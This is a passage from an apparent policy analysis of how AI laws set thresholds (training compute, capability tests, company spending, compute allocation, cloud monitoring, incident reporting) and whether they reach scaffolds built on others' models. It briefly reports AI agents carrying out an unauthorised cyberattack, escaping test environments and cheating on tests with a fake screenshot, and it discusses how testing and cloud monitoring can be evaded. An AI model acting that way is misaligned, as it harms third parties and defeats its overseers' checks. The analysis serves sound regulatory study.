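If another company already sells a well-known tool for finding software flaws, the developer of the 5×10^25 model should therefore test its model in a comparable tool. The start-up's scaffold is harder to anticipate because it doesn't exist when the developer runs its tests. The start-up may then spend months on it, while under the code 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The start-up may also have private data or tools that the developer lacks.

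Automatic search for better scaffolds could narrow this gap. A search that uses 2×10^21 FLOP takes only 0.004% of the compute of a 5×10^25 FLOP training run, so a developer could run many searches before release. It should do so because Claude Opus 4.8 mastered one game only when it could rewrite its scaffold, an ability that tests with a fixed scaffold would have missed.

But a search needs tasks and a way to score them, so it improves performance only on the dangerous tasks that testers have thought to include. A developer could search for scaffolds that find flaws in web browsers and never learn that another scaffold makes the model good at attacking factory equipment. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that proving a model lacks a capability is very difficult.

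Developers also tend to focus on present methods in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that prepares its models for testing with "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" in mind. The company says it also accounts for automated AI research that could lead to further enhancements. The reviewers praised that but gave the framework only 25 per cent for how it accounts for later enhancements in its tests. They wanted more detail on reasoning models, whose capabilities often grow with more inference.

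The European code deals with later scaffolds in two ways. When a signatory judges a model's risks acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for possible improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. It must also keep monitoring the model after release, for instance by following software repositories and public forums and by giving independent evaluators free access.

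If the signatory has reason to think that its safety case no longer holds, which can happen because of new tools, more inference compute or new uses in other products, it must reassess the risks and update its report to the Commission's AI Office. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months. If enhancements improve threefold each year, they would improve by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. Each new test takes account of the improvements so far, so the margin needed with regular testing is much smaller than a buffer meant to last for years.

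The six-month rule has exceptions that matter for scaffolds. It doesn't apply to older models once the company has clearly better ones on the market, even if start-ups still build on the older ones. It also doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances", which include its access to tools and computing power, have stayed the same. A developer might argue that an outside company's scaffold changes none of these in the model itself. The code's emphasis on system risks weakens that argument, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

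These duties could reveal the start-up's system if the start-up publishes its scaffold, if evaluators build something similar or if an incident draws attention to it. They don't apply to the 9×10^24 model.

### The case for keeping the threshold

Transformer defends compute thresholds mainly on grounds of cost. Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and without a filter, every developer would have to run them on every new model. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not, and most of the models tested would be very unlikely to be dangerous. Counting FLOP costs almost nothing by comparison. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, also thinks compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny.

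Good elicitation strengthens the cost argument. If a proper test includes searching for scaffolds, trying several inference budgets and repeating the work every six months, a regulator has even more reason to choose carefully which models to test. Transformer assumed, however, that dangerous capabilities would appear first in the models with the most training compute. That was reasonable in 2024, but Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP makes it harder to rely on a threshold that high.

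The disclosure also affects the defence that a strong scaffold is usually built on a covered model. Most of the striking results above did use models at or near the frontier, but whether the law covers those models depends on its threshold. A start-up that builds on a Claude model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP is using a covered model in the EU but not in California. The defence is therefore much stronger for the European threshold than for the American ones.

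Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) objects that compute is a cost, which companies try to reduce even without regulation. Banks also face stricter rules above a certain size, but most banks want to grow, whereas no developer wants a larger computing bill. If regulators keep raising the threshold, they will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models. If they leave it fixed, falling compute prices will gradually bring much of the industry under the rules. Heim and Koessler's point that cutting compute weakens a model holds only while methods stay the same, and developers have a strong incentive to improve them.

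Critics can also reply that a regulator can cover a model without learning what scaffolds other people build on it. Under the European code, signatories are supposed to tell downstream companies how to report serious incidents, but that doesn't oblige a start-up to describe its scaffold or announce that its system has become much better at finding flaws. The developer might notice unusual requests if the start-up rents the model, but is unlikely to if the start-up downloads it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is well above the European threshold, and Meta published its weights. Anyone with enough chips can build a private scaffold around it without Meta or the AI Office seeing the requests.

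## Triggers based on what a model or system can do

A rule could impose duties on any model or system with a dangerous ability, regardless of training compute. The EU's AI Act already does this in principle, because its strictest model rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities" and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A real capability trigger would cover the 9×10^24 model if it could, for example, break into company networks. A similar trigger for systems could cover the start-up that sells a tool for finding software flaws. Both triggers need measurements that are harder to make and easier to manipulate than a count of operations.

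### From an ability to a duty

To write a capability trigger, lawmakers have to choose an ability, a test for it, a score, a standard of elicitation (how hard testers must try to bring out the ability) and the duty that follows. Suppose they choose the ability to break into networks and test it on 100 simulated company networks. Testers must use a scaffold with ordinary hacking tools and may spend $10,000 on inference. If the model breaks into at least 50 of the networks, its developer must have outside experts review its safeguards before release.

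Chance can sometimes put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. If results on different networks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent will still score 50 or more about 18 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 55 per cent will score below 50 about 13 per cent of the time. Testing on four times as many networks would halve the typical error but cost four times as much.

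The standard of elicitation matters more. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any given network on one attempt, and the scaffold can tell when an attempt has worked. With n attempts per network, the expected score is

100 × (1 − 0.9^n)

Six attempts give 47 and seven give 52, so the seventh attempt takes the model over the threshold without any change to its weights. Differences in budget can also change how real models compare. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

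A trigger therefore has to say how hard the testers must try. Goemans and colleagues call the absolute limit of a model's capability "an increasingly elusive target". They report that developers increasingly ask instead what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. As a formula, the score that matters is then

S(M, B, T) = max over H in A(B, T) of s(M, H)

Here s(M, H) is the test score of model M in scaffold H, and A(B, T) is the set of scaffolds that an actor with budget B could build and run within time T. Lawmakers could choose B and T to match particular attackers. A criminal gang might have $50,000 and three months, while a state would have far more of both.

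Testers can try only some of the scaffolds in this set, so their result is a lower limit. A score of 60 shows that the trigger applies, but a score of 40 doesn't rule it out. The set also grows, because once someone publishes a good scaffold, every actor can start from it and get more from the same budget than they could the year before. Goemans and colleagues suggest using forecasts to estimate what tests have missed. They expect this to work better for inference gains, which follow fairly regular trends, than for systems gains. They doubt that a developer can anticipate everything others might elicit, even with a standard based on actors and resources.

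### Who has to run the test

Nobody knows whether a capability-based duty applies until someone has tested the model or system, so the law needs a separate rule about who must test. Requiring every developer to test would bring back the burden that compute thresholds avoid. If testing is voluntary, the developers with the most to lose can skip it.

Rules usually use compute to decide which systems must be tested. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems cross a compute threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before selling those systems. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight. Under the bill text on congress.wiki, the plan must analyse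 findings on weaponization potential, self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, and recommend standards and licensing requirements.

Under this arrangement, test results can affect the duties, but compute still determines who gets tested. The 9×10^24 FLOP model would not be tested if testing began at the European threshold. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring developers to run a cheap test on every model above 10^24 FLOP and full elicitation only on those with high scores. But a cheap test would use a simple scaffold and could miss an ability that appears only in a better one, as with Claude Opus 4.8 in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

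Developers who want to avoid the duty also have a reason to test badly. A developer whose model has a true success rate of 55 per cent could run the network test five times, with fresh networks each time, and have about an even chance of getting at least one score below 50, which it could then report alone. Requiring developers to log every run could stop this, but it is harder to prove that a developer deliberately chose a mediocre scaffold. The problem is worse if the law only requires developers to report what they find. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Unless another rule required testing, a developer could avoid having anything to report by not looking for those capabilities.

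Outside testers have less reason than developers to aim for a low score. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with each other, independent testers and national security authorities, who could contribute specialised scaffolds or restricted data. Outside testers would need access before release and enough time to build a better scaffold than the developer's.

### Measuring what a system adds

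Goemans and colleagues think that most products built on frontier models, such as language-learning apps and legal assistants, do not meaningfully advance capability, and that frontier safety duties for their makers may be neither feasible nor useful. They make an exception for providers whose systems are significantly more capable than the base model. These providers could test their systems and add safeguards much as model developers do, especially if the systems are for coding, AI research or cybersecurity. Goemans and colleagues don't specify how large the gain in capability must be, and they call for better ways to measure such gains.

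One possible measure is the uplift, U:

U = s(M, H) − s(M, H₀)

H is the provider's scaffold and H₀ is a reference scaffold. Testers would run the same model in both, on the same tasks and with the same inference budget.

The measured uplift depends heavily on the reference. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scaffold that Meta-Harness found for Opus 4.6 scores 18 points higher than Claude Code, the model developer's own product, but less than 2 points higher than the public scaffold that the search started from. A 10-point trigger would cover a company selling the new scaffold if the reference were Claude Code, but not if it were the public scaffold. If the reference were the bare model, which can't run commands, the trigger would cover nearly every agent on the market.

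The most useful baseline for a regulator is probably the best score that the model's developer reached in its own tests. The regulator already knows about that much capability, so any uplift above it is capability that the tests missed. Other companies could make this comparison only if developers published their scores, budgets and scaffolds in enough detail to repeat the tests. Similarly, Goemans and colleagues want developers to help system providers by issuing detailed model cards and explaining the purpose and limits of their evaluations.

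A large uplift may only reflect a weak reference scaffold, so a trigger should require both a dangerous score and a large uplift over the developer's own result. The resulting duty could lapse once a plain model catches up, as one did with Poetiq's puzzle solver within months. The new model's developer would then be the better company to regulate.

A scaffold that keeps rewriting itself after it is sold needs a different test, because its score at the time of sale soon goes out of date. Testers could let the system improve itself for a fixed time or budget and then measure the result. They would still have to guess which tasks customers will give it to practise on.

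### Finding the few systems that matter

Goemans and colleagues admit that it is hard to pick out the relevant providers from so many. Suppose 10,000 systems are on sale and ten of them have a large, dangerous uplift. A cheap screening test finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The regulator would have to examine about 510 systems closely to find the nine dangerous ones. Screening only systems built for cybersecurity, coding and AI research would make the list much shorter, but it would miss a general agent that turned out to be good at hacking.

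Another way to search is to monitor public results. Goemans and colleagues suggest that model developers watch benchmark leaderboards, GitHub and social media for new techniques. A regulator could have found Poetiq this way, since ARC Prize published its score. But if a high score brings legal duties, companies have less reason to submit one, and an attacker never would. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, the FRONTIER Act, one of the federal bills discussed below, would create a public registry of large model developers. Poetiq would not be on it because it is a start-up, not a large model developer.

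If someone publishes a scaffold as free code, the system may have no provider. The author sells nothing and supplies no model, and anyone can combine the code with a model of their choice. The scaffold may make one model much more capable and another less capable, and a volunteer can't test it with every model. A law could require authors to run some tests before publication, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

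Publication makes the measurement easier, because a regulator or model developer can download the scaffold and run it with every model the law covers, which they can't do with the start-up's private code. If the tests show a dangerous gain, a developer can restrict the relevant uses of a model it hosts, but not of one whose weights it has released. Goemans and colleagues recommend making society more resilient to harms that no other measure prevents. For a free tool that finds software flaws, that would include helping defenders use it to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

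Goemans and colleagues also report the objection that duties on systems are premature, because the companies are so numerous and varied that regulators would spread their resources too thin. They answer that governments should prepare such measures before model-level rules have clearly failed. This is a good argument for developing the measurements now, but a weaker one for imposing the duties before anyone can measure uplift reliably.

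### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress made several proposals on frontier AI in the second half of 2026, none of which is law. Only one of the four below would clearly apply to a company that builds a scaffold on someone else's model.

| Proposal | Whom or what it covers | Role of capability | Would it reach the start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Companies that trained a model with over 10^26 operations | Large developers set their own risk thresholds | No |
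| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Evaluation before the government approves release | Only if "model" includes systems built on one |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier AI companies | Government tests, safety standards and possible limits on growth | Probably not directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or entity | The ban depends on what a system can do | Yes, if its system has the banned abilities |

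Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and it went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses compute to define frontier developers. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A large developer must set risk thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess each frontier model against them and use the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for this process, but the developer would choose the thresholds.

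The start-up has trained nothing, so the July text does not cover it. The bill counts a modification toward the compute total only if the developer applies it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), says the total includes "any subsequent substantial modification", which might seem to include the start-up's work.

The bill would do more to regulate scaffolds that developers build themselves. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and its examples include "adding a new feature". A developer that released a powerful new scaffold might therefore have to publish a new disclosure, even if the scaffold took little compute to build. California's SB 53 does not define the equivalent term.

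The July text would also let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are an argument for lowering the threshold. Such advances are the most likely reason that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised version with two newer proposals and call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, is the strictest about releases. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues don't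 report how the bill defines an advanced model. If the definition covers only the trained model, the start-up could build whatever it liked on an approved one.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closer to a true capability trigger. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes duties for "frontier labs", which would not normally include the start-up.

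The draft could still affect the start-up through its supplier. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that liability covers models running in other companies' scaffolds, a developer would have good reason to ask what its customers are building and turn some of them away.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This limit would need a standard of elicitation too, because a developer could show rapid growth without changing a model's weights by testing it in a better scaffold, or hide growth by testing a new model in a worse one. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, while several of the scaffold searches described earlier took hours or days.

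The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has the broadest trigger. It would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying a superintelligent system, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The summary defines this as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the ban covers systems and has no compute threshold, it could apply directly to a scaffold builder.

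The phrase about easy modification could also apply to the base model. If an easy scaffold search would bring a model to human level, its developer might be breaking the law before anyone had run the search. No other proposal here covers a model because of what a scaffold could add to it. But the summary doesn't specify how easy the modification must be, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. This vagueness is serious because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

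The bill also targets "precursor" traits, abilities that may appear before superintelligence. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, says the bill would outlaw "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The summary also names unauthorised cyberattacks and describes a new agency that would supervise the removal of such capabilities. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The Hugging Face break-in, an unauthorised cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, supports the objection.

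The start-up's tool might have such a trait if the law means the ability to attack, but not if it means a tendency to attack without permission. If the ability comes from the scaffold, removing it from the start-up's product would do little once other people had the code.

### California's three tests for a definition

SB 53 lists what the California Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. The list includes whether people can tell before they train or deploy a model that the law will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

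A compute trigger gives the most advance notice, because developers plan large training runs carefully. A capability score gives some notice, because it is available before deployment, though not before training. The start-up could measure its uplift only after building the scaffold, and its status might change if the model's developer later published better test results. The ban's wording on easy modification gives the least notice, because a developer would have to predict what other people's scaffolds could add.

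Compute is also the easiest to determine, even though people dispute which later training counts. A capability trigger needs a measurement with an agreed test, scaffold and budget, and an uplift trigger needs two. Comparing a system with human performance across a broad range of tasks would require many tests and a decision about which humans to use.

Capability triggers can be easier for outsiders to verify than compute triggers. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude models in 2026 and had no way to check, but anyone with access to a released model can test what it does. A high score shows that the model meets the trigger, though a low score doesn't rule it out. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, such as the stronger one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, or private systems like the start-up's.

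The statute also requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier model accurate, so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The compute threshold identified those models poorly in 2026. The department must also align its definition with a federal one where that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, California would therefore have a reason to keep 10^26.

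The EU can designate models below its threshold, which avoids some of these difficulties because developers don't have to decide whether their own models are dangerous enough. They still can't know a model's status before training, though. SB 53 has no equivalent power, so a smaller Claude model would stay outside the law even if a test showed it was dangerous.

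## Triggers based on companies, compute use and incidents

A law that places duties on AI companies could cover a small but dangerous Claude model without counting its training compute or testing it. Other proposed triggers are what a company does with its chips, how customers use cloud services, and whether an AI system has done something unexpected. These triggers would cover some scaffolds that a compute threshold doesn't, but mostly those that large AI companies build themselves.

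### The company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that a company's duties begin when its AI spending passes a threshold. The paper's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the spending test with a training compute threshold. The company would calculate its spending from its own accounts.

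Scaffolds are one of their reasons for moving away from model-based triggers. They ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Running the two together could create a risk that neither poses alone.

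Some risks don't come from a model. For example, a foreign government might steal a powerful training method that a company failed to protect. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes a similar point against rules that only block dangerous releases, since a thief could use stolen methods even if the company never built a dangerous model.

A company-based law also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could regularly report on major new capabilities in any of its models or systems. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, including a decision to build an existing model into a new system. If a large lab found a scaffold that doubled its model's success rate at finding software flaws, it would have to report this even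 if the search for the scaffold had used a tiny fraction of the model's training compute. The lab would still have to measure the gain and deal with the difficulties of elicitation.

The start-up is far below the $1 billion threshold. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, its scaffold search of 2×10^21 FLOP would cost about $1,400, roughly a millionth of that amount. Even a much richer scaffold builder might not be covered, because the sample wording counts only work intended to "develop or train" advanced models. A firm could spend $2 billion on scaffolds for other companies' models and argue that none of it counted. Lawmakers could fix that by including research on systems, but the start-up would still spend too little to be covered.

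Whether the trigger covers a model below the compute threshold depends on who trained it. The trigger would cover every Claude model, assuming Anthropic spends more than $1 billion a year on research. But renting the chips to train the 9×10^24 FLOP model would cost only about $6 million, so a firm that spends well under $1 billion a year on research could train it without being covered.

Revenue is a worse trigger by itself, because it would cover large companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarkets, and miss a well-funded laboratory with no product yet. California uses revenue only to add duties for companies that already have a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

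The obvious way to evade a spending test is to split a company into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already handle this in other areas, such as banking, where rules treat companies under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few firms are at the frontier. But a common-control rule would not treat the start-up and the lab whose model it rents as one company, because the start-up is independent of the lab and isn't evading the test.

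Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their trigger could miss too much if dangerous abilities spread to systems well behind the frontier, and say they have no "very good answer" for that case. Strict rules on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

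Goemans and colleagues likewise see company rules as a foundation for other measures. For example, a company could require extra review before releasing a scaffold that unlocks unexpected abilities. They warn that such reviews can turn into box-ticking and that licences may protect established companies from competition. They also warn that company rules work poorly for open-weight models and decentralised development.

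American proposals have mostly drawn the same boundary. A federal draft that circulated in June 2026 focused on frontier developers and left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The executive branch has also considered a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. According to Lawfare, it would bind all frontier AI developers. Whether that included the start-up would depend on how the body defined a developer.

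### How a company uses its chips

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace the frontier", or control how quickly more capable AI appears. In November, Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what this would mean in practice.

One of the more concrete answers, published the same week, is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). It proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute among different kinds of work. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities. In the paper's example, research on capabilities takes 64 per cent of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent.

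The company might publish these figures every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

The disclosures could support a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work. In a post announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by a year. A law would still need to specify which companies must disclose, and a spending test is an obvious way to do that.

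A large lab's scaffold search would probably count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety, and they include inference that supports such research inside the company. The definition in Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) is more detailed but leaves more room for argument, because it can exclude "narrow product development". A company might put the scaffold for its coding product in that category, even though its researchers could use the same scaffold to work faster. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than too little, which favours counting the scaffold. They also say that dropping the product exemption would make the definition easier to apply.

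If the start-up rents the model from the lab, the lab would record the start-up's search under a different category, serving customers, which the proposal is meant to expand. In the example of a paced company, customers' share of compute rises from 19 to 51 per cent, while the share for capabilities falls to about 20 per cent.

An earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), goes further. It would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work whose code and results the company publishes. It also describes a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on outside customers. No lab could train a stronger model during the pause, but customers could keep searching for better scaffolds, with much more inference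 available than before.

### Whether cheap work can be ignored

Westover and Sheffield assume that activities using little compute are negligible, so it hardly matters how a definition classifies them. Under this assumption, the start-up's search would count as negligible if a large lab ran it.

An H100 chip at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4×10^14 FLOP per second, so a search of 2×10^21 FLOP takes

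2 × 10^21 / (4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 1,400 chip-hours

Suppose the lab has computing power equal to a million H100s. It then has 336 million chip-hours in a two-week reporting period, and the search uses 0.0004 per cent of them. A 6 per cent error could hide more than 14,000 such searches. Even if the searches were classified correctly, a 15 per cent cap would allow about 36,000 of them.

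The assumption is reasonable if the goal is to slow AI development overall. Large training runs and experiments use most of the compute, and a lab that can't run them will progress more slowly. Tests by Wang and colleagues and by Brilliantov and colleagues also showed that a more elaborate scaffold often adds little to a good simple one.

But the gain from a scaffold has little to do with how much compute went into finding it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, moving Opus 4.6 from Claude Code to a public scaffold raised its score far more than the search that followed. A scaffold can also let a lab do more with limited compute. Han's scaffold nearly halved token use, so an agent could do almost twice as many tasks with the same inference compute. If a lab's research agents improved that much, the improvement would partly offset a compute cap on capabilities work. The cap would also give the lab a stronger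 reason to look for such savings.

The assumption is therefore safest for small jobs whose results have small effects, and much less safe when a search that uses little compute produces something that then runs in thousands of compute-heavy experiments. Under a better rule, companies would report large changes in what their research agents can do, however little compute the change took, but this would bring back the problem of measuring capability.

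Dean and Larsen worry about other loopholes, especially misclassified work and compute outside the company's records. For example, a lab could pay a contractor to run a scaffold search on another company's chips. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't doing this.

A waiting period before a new model can help with AI research has a related weakness, because a lab could put an older model in a much better scaffold without starting another wait. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of perhaps nine months from the end of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also calls for speed limits on AI improving AI. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

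### What cloud companies could notice

Cloud companies rent out chips and run models for other businesses, so they can see some activity that no AI developer reports. Goemans and colleagues consider having these companies check customers' identities, scan a selected part of customers' activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual amounts of inference without reading any content.

The last method suits tasks that are easy to misuse and benefit from a lot of inference, such as finding software flaws. Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. If a classifier flagged possible misuse and the same customer's inference use surged, the cloud company might have good reason to inspect that customer's logs. It could leave the logs alone if the activity matched a verified customer's legitimate business.

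The start-up would probably pass this check. Its search needs about 1,400 chip-hours, which eight H100s could supply in just over a week, and many ordinary customers use more. If the cloud company noticed the search, it would find a security business looking for software flaws, as it would expect. The pattern of use would not show that the start-up's new scaffold finds far more flaws than the old one.

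An attacker might also avoid attention. In the earlier example, spending 100,000 times the usual inference on a single answer would occupy one H100 for about six days. For the same reason, Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous uses will stay unusual enough to stand out. An attack with hundreds of agents would be easier to spot, but the capable system would already exist by then.

Privacy is the main objection to monitoring cloud customers more closely. Goemans and colleagues report that critics consider identity checks for these customers incompatible with privacy rules. Reading customers' data is even more intrusive, and many contracts forbid it. To monitor customers who rent chips and run their own software, cloud companies might need better confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine processing it. Even then, monitoring at the necessary scale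 might be illegal or too expensive. Cloud companies would also need to coordinate.

None of this would help much with a large lab's internal scaffold. If the lab uses its own chips, no outside cloud company sees the search, and if it rents them, the cloud company can't pick the search out of the lab's enormous normal workload. No cloud company or other outsider sees someone running an open-weight model on a private machine.

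### Reports after something unexpected

An incident trigger depends on what happened, so it could apply regardless of which model or scaffold caused the event. Arnold and Llerena argue for a much broader trigger than those in the state laws. They would require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but the developer wouldn't have to establish either first.

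Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in without anyone having to decide whether the agents had been deceptive. The rule could also require labs to report near misses, such as an agent finding a way out of its test environment but going no further.

A broad definition could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. A regulator probably doesn't need an urgent report of every such attempt. Arnold and Llerena would let officials revise the list of reportable events as they learn more, and let companies combine less serious events in periodic, anonymised reports. In urgent cases, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it had dealt with the problem.

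They also want more useful reports. The state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, which wouldn't show whether an agent broke out of a well-secured environment or a badly built one. To determine whether the scaffold was responsible, an investigator would also need to know which tools the agent had, how much inference it used, and whether the same model had behaved this way in a simpler scaffold.

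Arnold and Llerena write about frontier developers. To cover the start-up, a law would have to place the duty on whoever runs the system as well as the company that trained the model. The duty would cost the start-up almost nothing until something went wrong, so the usual objection that rules burden small firms is weaker here than for testing or audits.

Someone still has to notice the event and identify its source. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers, which could help a victim trace an attack to the company running the agent. A criminal using a free scaffold would presumably remove the identifier, and wouldn't file a report. That might leave only the victim or a cloud company able to report the attack.

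The larger limit is that an incident trigger takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Reports of near misses can give some warning, but a scaffold can make a system much more dangerous without causing any incident. If its search worked as planned, the start-up would have nothing to report unless the law counted the new ability itself as an incident, which would make the rule a capability trigger.

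### The triggers compared

The table applies the main existing and proposed triggers to four cases. The efficient model is the 9×10^24 FLOP model from the earlier examples. The large lab's scaffold runs only inside the company, on a model the law already covers. The small firm rents a covered model and sells a system built on it. In the last case, a volunteer publishes a free scaffold and other people run it on an open-weight model.

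| Trigger | Efficient model below the threshold | Large lab's internal scaffold | Small firm's scaffold on a covered model | Free scaffold on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Covers the model only | Covers the model only | Covers the model only, if it is large enough |
| A modifier's training compute (EU) | No | No | No | No |
| Designation by the regulator (EU) | Yes, if the Commission learns of the danger | Adds nothing, since the law covers the model | Adds nothing, for the same reason | Could cover the model's developer |
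| High-risk purpose (EU) | Only in a system with a listed use | Only for a listed use | Only for a listed use | Only for a listed use |
| Dangerous score for a model | Yes, if someone has to test it | Yes, if testers use the scaffold | Covers the developer, if its testers find a similar scaffold | Covers the developer, but nobody can recall the weights |
| Dangerous score and large uplift for a system | No, without a scaffold | Perhaps not, if the lab's own result is the baseline | Yes, if someone tests it | Often no provider to regulate |
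| Ban on superintelligent systems | Only if it could easily reach human level | Only at human level | Only at human level | Only at human level, and hard to enforce |
| Company's spending or revenue | Only if its developer is large | Yes | No | No |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities | Counts the training, if the developer must disclose | Counts the search, but it is too small to restrain | Counts it as serving customers | No |
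| Waiting period before use in AI research | Only if a covered company uses it for research | No, once the model is old enough | No | No |
| Unusual cloud use | Only if customers' use stands out | Unlikely | Unlikely, if the business is legitimate | Only on rented chips |
| Unexpected incident | After an event, if the rule covers smaller models | After an event | After an event, if the rule covers whoever runs the system | After an event, if a victim or cloud company reports it |
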